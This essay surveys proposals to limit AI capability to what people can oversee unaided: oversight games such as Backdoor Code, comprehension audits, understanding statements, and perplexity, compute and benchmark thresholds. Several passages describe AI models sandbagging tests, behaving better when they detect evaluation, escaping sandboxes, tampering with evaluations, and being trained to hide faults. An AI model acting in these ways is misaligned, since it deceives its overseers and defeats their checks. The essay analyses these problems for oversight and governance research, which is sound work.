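This example is the special case of the model in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* in which skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. In the paper's general results, chains also beat a single step when checking has an advantage, and the best number of steps grows with the lead. Without that advantage, one step is always best. With a lead of 800, for example, one step succeeds 1% of the time and four steps succeed only 0.3% of the time.

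The four games have lines of different slopes, so their results vary more. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps did best over a middle range of gaps, and one step did best beyond it because the Houdinis' skill overtook the Guards'. The success rates in the earlier table are for nested oversight at a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game, and they fall further as the gap grows.

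Chains also help less when oversight has to be more reliable. For a two-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 95% of the time. In the simplified model, chains let people oversee a more capable system at the 90% standard only if checking is worth more than about 630 points. If it is worth less, adding AI overseers lowers the limit. Supporters of the unaided limit can use this as a quantitative version of Krueger's worry, although nobody knows how many points checking is worth for any real task.

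Engels and colleagues also assume the trustworthiness that Krueger says is missing. They treat the first Guard as trustworthy, and each Houdini that loses becomes the trusted Guard of the next step. But catching a model's backdoor doesn't make the model safe to rely on. Their calculation also treats the steps as independent, though they acknowledge that errors in real oversight could compound from one step to the next. Their Houdinis schemed only because the prompt told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

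### Nobody has scored a human overseer

Every player in these experiments was a model. People and chess programs can be rated on one scale because they play each other, but there is no agreed score for human overseers of AI.

Researchers could score human overseers without deciding how generally capable a human is, because a Guard's score depends only on how often it beats Houdinis with known scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel of reviewers catches three-quarters of the faults hidden by a model whose Houdini score is 1,000. The panel's Guard score would be about 1,191, and the reviewers would catch at least 90% of the faults only if the model's Houdini score were 809 or lower. Researchers could then use the fitted line between Houdini scores and general ability to estimate how capable a model with a score of 809 is. That capability would be the limit for this panel and this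 task.

Such a score would apply only to the conditions of the test, including the time allowed for each program. The contests present one case at a time, so they don't test whether overseers can handle a large volume of cases. The test would also need to include sound programs, to count false alarms. The Houdini would have to perform at its full ability, because a model that underperformed would make its overseers look better than they are.

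An experiment would probably also overstate how well people oversee AI in ordinary work, because participants have nothing to do except oversee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user of an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences.

General ability may also be the wrong measure to plot oversight performance against. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to seem right, its programming barely improved, but the evaluators' lead over it shrank from about 150 Elo points to 15. A limit on general ability would have missed that change. Chatbot Arena ratings have a related weakness. They come from people's votes, so, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, they may partly reflect what people like rather than how intelligent a model is.

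### The least that people must understand

Contests measure whether overseers catch faults. Another group of proposals asks whether they understand the work well enough to have a chance.

*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least that a person in a given role must understand about a task, while using AI, for their oversight to remain meaningful. Below the threshold, people still sign off on work and have the authority to stop it, but they couldn't work out what had gone wrong in an emergency. Lin and colleagues call this "empty oversight".

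They argue that AI erodes understanding even in people who are trying hard. Someone who receives a finished answer skips deciding which assumptions matter and what could go wrong, which they would have to do to solve the problem themselves. They may also stop checking sooner if the answer reads well. Normally nobody notices the loss, because the AI makes up for it. More reliable AI doesn't necessarily help, since people then see fewer failures to learn from.

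The threshold differs from three better-known problems with automation. Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion too readily, complacency is watching the machine less closely, and deskilling is losing the ability to do the job by hand. An overseer with none of these problems could still see an alarm and not know which assumption had failed. Lin and colleagues expect programmers to know how the software is meant to work and how it might fail, and doctors to notice contradictions and know when to escalate a case. They don't expect programmers to memorise syntax or doctors to diagnose without AI.

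Their most debatable claim is that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining gradually. This is plausible for one person facing one emergency, where missing a single idea can prevent a diagnosis. But people would reach their thresholds at different times on different tasks, so a company that tracked the average might see only a slow decline and never know when to act.

Lin and colleagues don't want to cap automation, so they could accept a system that exceeds the unaided limit. Their argument still matters for the limit, because if using AI makes people worse at judging work by themselves, a limit based on this year's overseers could be too high for next year's, and somebody would have to keep repeating the tests.

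### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues with the principle, but say that Lin and colleagues' framework doesn't explain how to apply it to frontier AI. Comprehension audits are meant to fill that gap. Independent auditors would examine whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it, and the work would stop if they didn't.

The auditors begin by choosing a contribution, such as a new training recipe, a dataset or a completed experiment. They may choose at random, by importance, or because warning signs such as fewer review comments suggest nobody was paying attention. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

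They then prepare without telling the team, reading the code, design documents and records of past decisions and planning their questions. Once they notify the team, the meeting has to follow soon enough that nobody can make up for missing knowledge by studying. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution counts as "Unable to Assess" and faces the same restrictions as a failure until the meeting takes place.

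The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer questions about each important aspect. Contributors also have to say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what people understood when they approved it.

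Contributors need a deep understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, but only good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain the model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands.

A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the team fixes a gap, or fail. If it fails, the developer must pause all releases of systems that depend on it, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release, and the company must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

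Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. Coding agents wrote about 70% of it. The team lead explains the design well and says that the system excludes any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The system could therefore have promoted a version whose run never finished, and nobody present knows whether it did. The contribution fails, although people had reviewed every code change and the usual indicators all looked good.

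In the other case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, runs the test again, and reports only the second result. Under questioning she can list the possible causes but admits that she can't justify leaving out the first run. Her team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues regard this as an error of judgement by someone who understands her work, which the audit isn't supposed to punish. Passing teams in such cases may encourage honesty, but it also lets a contribution through with a serious fault. An audit can show that a team is equipped to oversee its work, but the working definition of the unaided limit also requires evidence that the team catches the faults.

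### What 17 audits can detect

Nobody could audit everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n audits find one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 25% and 17 audits, this is 1 − 0.75^17, or 99.2%, which matches their claim that 17 audits a quarter would detect the problem 99% of the time. If only 5% of contributions would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding a failure, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits.

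Passing every audit is less reassuring than these figures suggest. If 16% of a developer's contributions would fail, the developer still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 17 audits. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If half of the teams that should fail persuade the auditors to pass them, the chance of detecting a 25% failure rate drops from 99% to 90%.

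Audits can also detect a problem without stopping it. Suppose a developer produces 2,000 contributions in a quarter and nobody properly understands 500 of them. Seventeen random audits would halt about four of the 500. The rest would go ahead unless the developer treated those four as evidence of a wider failure and slowed down, so the penalties for repeated failures matter a great deal. Audits might also work partly by deterrence. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

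No developer has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting set-up. They would measure whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps in anyone's understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff were well informed or the test was weak.

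An audit would set the limit at the point where teams start to fail it, whereas a threshold on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, fixes a maximum capability in advance. As AI systems did more of the research, teams would presumably find it harder to explain, and when they failed, the developer would have to slow down, hire more people or give the AI less to do. A company with knowledgeable staff could have a higher limit than one without, which seems right because the limit concerns human oversight. But the audits test oversight of research and engineering, and a model's users may understand far less than the people who built it.

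### A register of what decision-makers do not understand

An executive who approves the release of a model can't personally understand every part of it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that such decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which they claim to understand enough to make the decision and give evidence that others can challenge.

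The statement covers the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision over an alternative. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if circumstances changed, challenge it, and say how to revise it. They might have to defend the safety argument without automated help, or respond to an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw.

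They also have to list what they don't understand in a register, which Barrett and colleagues call a residual-incomprehension register. Each entry records how well the person understands the item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. For example, an executive may not know how a test works but need only its result. The executive records that gap but doesn't have to act on it. If the decision does depend on understanding the item, the executive has to close the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

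The register is useful because the approval forms it would replace don't show such gaps. Its weakness is that it allows people to rely on someone else. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers, but they leave open how to show that such a chain is justified. For oversight to count as unaided, the chain has to end with a person who understands the matter directly. If the safety engineers rely on an AI system's analysis, the chief executive does too, no matter how many people sign off in between.

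Over 12 weeks, a team of four applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They couldn't make a convincing case for deploying it as first planned, so they narrowed the plan and changed the decision under review to whether the company should invest in better safeguards. Writing the statements also made team members admit that they didn't fully understand the case they had built. This is encouraging, but the team devised the tests of understanding without taking them. Nobody yet knows whether a real executive could pass, or whether passing would lead to better decisions.

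### What a pass leaves open

People may cram for these tests. A team told on Monday of an audit on Thursday could have an AI system tutor it in the meantime and then answer well. The team would now understand its work, but it would have approved that work without understanding it, and would presumably have done the same with the contributions that nobody audited. Short notice makes cramming harder, and follow-up questions can expose memorised answers. In the fictional case of the unfinished test runs, the team's first answers were good, and the gap appeared only when the auditor pressed further. A team could still cram before every approval, but that would be close to what the audits are meant to achieve.

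The auditors' use of AI is harder to deal with. Bodkin and colleagues let them use it to find material, to learn about the contribution, and for supporting analysis during the meeting, as long as they ask questions and grade answers from their own understanding. This has a similar problem to unit tests written by a model. If an AI system reads a thousand code changes and suggests ten topics for the meeting, a person can judge the answers on all ten without learning of an important topic the system left out. A review board would look for auditors who rely on AI too much, but it would see only the questions they asked. A developer could test for missed topics by planting errors in a few contributions and seeing whether the auditors' questions touched on them. For the audit to be strictly unaided, people would have to choose the topics themselves, which would take longer and leave time for fewer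 audits.

The most fundamental difficulty is that people can understand how a model was built without knowing how it will behave. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. A team might explain its training data, code and experiments perfectly and still not know whether the resulting model would lie to a customer under pressure. Engineers have long had to pass examinations before they run nuclear plants, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the theory of those plants is well understood. A language model's behaviour emerges from training, and nobody can determine it by reading the code.

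The audits excuse contributors from explaining a model's internals because otherwise every team would fail, including the teams behind models that almost nobody considers dangerous, and the limit would be set far below today's chatbots. But with this exemption, a developer could pass every audit and still release a model whose behavior nobody can predict. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and describe the audits as an early warning and a brake that don't by themselves make automated AI research safe.

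Testing predictions would come closer to what the limit requires. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be especially important for decision-makers to demonstrate. Before a new model's test results came in, its developers could write down what they expected it to do in unfamiliar situations, and auditors could compare these forecasts with the results. Developers whose forecasts were repeatedly wrong would have shown that they didn't understand the model, however well they could explain its code. The comparison would be unreliable if the tests of the model were poor.

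## Setting the limit by testing the systems

Testing overseers is slow, and the results hold only for the people who took the test. A limit would be easier for developers and regulators to apply if they could measure it on the AI system itself. OpenAI wants to base the limit on how well a model predicts text. Others would limit computing power or scores on ability tests.

### Perplexity

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

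For example, the line of code "return total / count" might have four tokens, to which a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.77. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the cross-entropy loss or just the loss. For N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to that power, which here is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero. Researchers measure perplexity on text held out of the training data so that a model can't score well by memorising it.

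Developers usually measure this on the base model, which has learned to predict text (pretraining) but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning and other later training (post-training).

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Jakub Pachocki released the company's log-perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5. He linked some of them to abilities that appeared at about the same time.

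| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer |
| A later model that Pachocki doesn't name | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he can't predict |

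The differences look small. GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the model that scored 0.76 gave it about 47%. A model that scored 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's window for future models, would give it 50%. Nobody could tell from these percentages that one model would chat and another would solve research problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

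He still thinks perplexity is the best single measure of progress, because he believes pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later training mostly draws them out. Perplexity has also stayed informative, whereas the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4.

Pachocki argues for a limit because he thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He compares this to what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions started arriving one after another once it upgraded to the model at 0.76. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that this work would keep up with the advances in pretraining.

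He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a milestone they must reach before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning and are becoming less dependable. PYMNTS, a financial news site, noted that he did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

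OpenAI's figures suggest that there may be little time to agree on a limit. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted a trend to those figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, so it may not last. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

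### Abilities that perplexity misses

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his metric. The most serious for a limit on capability is that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can do far more than one that doesn't, even if both have the same base model and therefore the same score.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

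Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same objection with more data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but one with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, using the version of the index that Anthropic uses internally:

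| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

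The unaided limit covers everything a system can do after elicitation, so a base model's score can't show that a developer is complying. A perplexity limit could guarantee compliance only if somebody knew the most capability that later training could add. Later training and reasoning raised OpenAI's models from 127 points to 149 with almost no change in loss, and nobody knows how much more later training and reasoning could add to a base model at 0.76.

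In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, finds it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build even smarter ones without breaking the perplexity limit.

A limit on pretraining might also make systems harder to oversee. Kaplan warned that it could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach an agent to chase a score or pursue the wrong goal. A perplexity limit also would not discourage the kind of training that Wen and colleagues studied, which made faults harder for people to catch.

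Pachocki's best reply is that post-training needs good base models, and that recent advances in mathematics and cybersecurity came as pretraining was improving quickly. Mowshowitz accepts that the two happened together but questions how much of the gain in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since everything about these models keeps improving at once. A developer could test this by giving an old and a new base model the same post-training and comparing the results.

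### Comparing one company's score with another's

Two companies can get different scores for equally good predictions if they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file, each with a total loss of 200. If the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity, or average loss per token, is 0.80. If the second model's tokenizer produces 200 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. A limit that stops models scoring below 0.90 would stop the first and allow the second.

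Dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes avoids this problem. Both models in the example use about 0.29 bits per byte. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes an AI project's evaluation software that does this. Each model reads the same documents with its own tokenizer, and the software then assigns the losses to the underlying bytes.

Microsoft has shown that companies can compare scores if they cooperate. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, supports Pachocki's initiative. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, he reported that Microsoft's model MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He said the scores were directly comparable only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's data. He called this access a special case and expected that other laboratories would need to measure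 in bits per byte and use different test text.

The choice of text also matters. OpenAI uses text from its own codebase, which presumably favours models trained on a lot of code over equally capable models trained mostly on books. Pachocki admits that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all the leading companies. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a better score without building a better model.

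### What a lower score means

Another weakness on Pachocki's list is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. A lower score doesn't even guarantee more correct predictions. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved this months before his proposal. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, considered a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, always with confidence c, and is right a share a of the time:

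log-perplexity = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

This formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident scores 0.93. One that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident gets a better score, 0.61, even though it makes 50% more mistakes.

Averaging can also hide a mistake completely. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a model of a common type can copy some endless string of bits with near-certainty, it also copies some other long strings wrongly while its log-perplexity stays close to zero. For example, a model that correctly copies a long row of zeros still writes a zero at the end when the last bit is changed to a one. Log-perplexity is averaged over the whole string, so a single wrong bit hardly changes it.

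This matters to overseers because a serious fault can be just as small. If one token in a 1,000-token program determines whether the program is secure, and a model gives the safe choice a probability of 1%, that adds less than 0.005 to the model's log-perplexity on the safe version. But Veličković and colleagues were studying how to choose between models, and their results are a weak objection to using perplexity to follow a trend. Better-judged confidence is unlikely to explain most of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to a model that solves open problems.

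The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. This floor is above zero because some text is unpredictable. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have covered 59% of the distance to it, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would have covered only a third. Pachocki expects that as models near the floor, smaller improvements in score will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If limits were set at equal intervals of score, each could therefore permit a larger leap than the one before.

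### Gaming the limit

A developer could also make a capable model look weak. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model unable to output the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but they would have more trouble with changes that might be honest, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

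A company could also obey the limit while developing better training methods to use later. If the companies then relaxed the standard, or one of them broke it, a company's next model could suddenly gain much of the capability that the limit had prevented. Other developers could steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

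They still support Pachocki's proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and they think the time gained now could be worth the faster progress later. They also expect that once a standard exists, companies will be able to amend it if it is flawed.

A developer still can't tell from this which score corresponds to the limit of what humans can oversee unaided. Researchers would have to test human reviewers against models with different log-perplexities, and the answer would apply only to models with similar post-training.

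### Limits on computing power

The older proposal is to limit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for hard legal caps on compute for both training and running models, backed by security features in AI chips. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain.

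Compute has practical advantages over perplexity. A developer can work out before training whether a model would break the limit, and an inspector can count chips without seeing secret data. A cap on the compute used to run a system would also address the problem of how much work it produces, which neither perplexity nor a benchmark score measures. Aguirre wants such a cap partly to stop AI from operating too quickly, and a slower coding agent would give its reviewers fewer changes to check.

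The main drawback of a fixed compute cap is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cap permits the equivalent of three times as much compute after one year, nine times after two and 27 times after three. To keep a cap of 10^26 operations, for example, equally strict for three years, a government would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^24. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. After three years, the multiple is 8 if efficiency doubles each year and 64 if it quadruples.

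Recent claims about efficiency also vary widely. In October 2026, Suleyman told Microsoft employees that the company's base model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. He also claimed a twelvefold saving over DeepSeek, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which cites Business Insider. Microsoft later published a score of 0.819, which is evidence that its base model and OpenAI's are about equally good, but not that Microsoft's used less compute. The claimed savings are also differences between companies rather than yearly rates. A fourfold saving corresponds to a factor of 4 a year if the models are a year apart, but 16 if they are six months apart.

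Post-training is a problem for compute limits, as it is for perplexity. Epoch AI notes that the same amount of compute adds different amounts of capability depending on the kind of training, and thinks reasoning training probably adds more than pretraining. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. The large improvements in o1, o3 and GPT-5 came instead from reinforcement learning on existing base models.

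According to IT之家, Kaplan said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. A cap of 10^26 operations would have allowed most of them, even though frontier models were by then too capable for people to oversee without AI assistance.

Perplexity accounts for efficiency gains in pretraining better than compute does, because a model that predicts text better gets a lower score however little compute it used. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity for this reason. But compute is much easier for an outsider to check, so a government might use a compute threshold to decide which models to test and other measurements to decide which ones to stop.

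### Tests of what systems can do

Developers could instead set the limit by a system's score on tasks, measured after all its training and with its tools. Task scores fit the definition of capability better, and they reflect progress that perplexity misses. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

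The scores are uncertain, though. Epoch gives o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval covers almost three months of progress at the current rate. A limit of 148 would have allowed o3 under Epoch's estimate but forbidden it under Anthropic's estimate of 149.

Task-based tests also stop distinguishing between models once most of them solve nearly every problem. Somebody then has to write harder problems and decide how the new scores relate to the old ones. The new problems may contain mistakes, as 42% of FrontierMath's did.

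A harder problem is that a model may know when it is being tested. For example, a model that can do 60% of a set of tasks should exceed a limit set at 50%. But if it recognises half the tasks as tests, and deliberately fails half of the ones it could have solved among them, it scores 45% and comes in under the limit, though it can still do 60% outside the test. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it would make a limit least reliable for the systems best at recognising tests.

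Awareness affects tests of good behaviour in the opposite direction, because a model can behave better when it detects that it is being watched. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell as its models grew larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The larger models may be better aligned, but Kaplan cautioned that models have also become more aware of evaluation, which complicates the result. If a limit rises as test results improve, a model that had only become better at detecting tests could appear to qualify for a higher limit.

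Perplexity is probably less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance. Researchers calculate it from the probabilities a base model gives to existing text, before reinforcement learning has rewarded the model for succeeding at tests. The model therefore has little opportunity or reason to underperform, although its developer may have both the opportunity and a reason to make it do so.

Kaplan would use several measurements instead of one threshold. He suggests capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors working within the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. A rule could stop a system at whichever limit it reached first. With limits of 0.89 for log-perplexity and 145 for the capability index, such a rule would have stopped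 both GPT-4.5 and o3. But it would also stop some systems that people could oversee well.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Pachocki's post covered how developers should pass each limit, but not how far they should eventually go. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, addressed this in "People must remain in control of the future", which called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

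OpenAI would want limits even for perfectly aligned AI, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Aguirre had already argued in 2025 that many of the risks of superhuman AI would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Krueger makes a different argument, about whether people can know that a system is safe.

People would need to know when to stop even a perfectly aligned system, so its willingness to stop when told might not be enough to keep them in control. Suppose such a system ran a country's economic policy, and officials could cancel any decision but couldn't tell which decisions were good. They would have what Ditz and colleagues call causal power, without the knowledge to use it well. The system might carry out their wishes faithfully, but over time its own interpretation of those wishes would matter more than anything the officials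 decided. Whether that counts as losing control depends on whether people want only good results or also want to make the choices themselves. OpenAI clearly holds that people should make the choices.

A limit relative to people also needs a way to compare people with AI, and perplexity doesn't provide one. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", but hasn't said what score a person would get or how far below that score a model may go.

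The limit also depends on whether "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI. Suppose human ability is 100 and the rule allows systems up to 20 points above it, so developers can build a system at 120. If people using that system then count as being at 120, the next limit is 140, and the one after that is 160. The limit keeps rising even though nobody has become better at judging AI. If the limit were based on what people can do without AI, only better training, better conventional tools, more reviewers or more time could raise it.

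### Whether this is an unaided limit

OpenAI's proposal is based on the same concern as the unaided limit, that people should be able to understand and control what they build, but it would let AI do much of the judging. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, and Pachocki's example of a milestone is a better monitor. Developers generally use AI systems for monitoring because people can't read everything a frontier model writes. Kaplan disagrees with OpenAI about perplexity, but he also expects to rely on separate monitoring models, made more capable in proportion to the systems they monitor. He thinks they can help catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

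People can confirm an escape that a monitor reports, but to pass a threshold, a developer has to show that there were few or no escapes, which means trusting the monitor to catch them. The evidence for raising the limit would therefore come largely from AI-assisted oversight, and Krueger thought nobody had established the base case for that.

OpenAI's first threshold would probably also be well above the unaided limit. The new abilities that worry Pachocki lie at 0.68 to 0.70, below the scores of models whose work people already can't fully check. An unaided limit would require developers to restrict those models first, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let developers continue until they reached the threshold.

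Altman's summary suggests that human judgement would matter more later. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the near term, but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. If society's answer depended on what people could understand without AI assistance, OpenAI's limit could end up resembling a limit based on unaided human oversight, though the proposal doesn't require that answer.

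### Fixed and rising limits

Aguirre's caps are close to a fixed ceiling. He accepts that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, but only once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. Until then, better monitoring would not entitle a developer to a higher cap.

A fixed ceiling gives nobody a reason to exaggerate how safe a system is, because good safety results don't lead to permission to build a bigger one. But if the ceiling is too low, people lose useful systems without becoming any safer, and if it is too high, they are falsely reassured. A fixed ceiling can also loosen without anyone changing it. For example, a compute cap allows more capable systems as algorithms improve.

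A rising limit lets developers benefit from real advances in oversight, but it also gives them more to gain from each safety measurement. OpenAI's proposal bases the limit partly on confidence, which can grow without good evidence, for example because models have learned to recognise tests. The proposal also describes only how limits could rise, but a limit based on what people can oversee should fall if heavy use of AI made them worse at judging its work, as Lin and colleagues fear.

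OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of limiting speed instead, through an agreement to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. If developers halved the current rate on Epoch's index from 14 points a year to 7, a rise of 42 points would take six years instead of three. Overseers would have more time to prepare, but capability would still exceed what they could judge unless they improved just as quickly.

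The unaided limit is a fixed standard, but the level of AI capability it allows can rise or fall depending on how well reviewers judge at the time. Developers could use perplexity, compute and benchmark scores as early signs that they need to test reviewers on a new model, but none of these measures could replace that test.

### Who would decide

In 2023, OpenAI expected that the most powerful systems would eventually need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI also wanted strong public oversight of decisions about these systems. In its 2026 statement, OpenAI calls the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer", but doesn't name a body to answer it. Pachocki addressed his proposal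 to developers, and it is uncertain whether rivals would agree to it.

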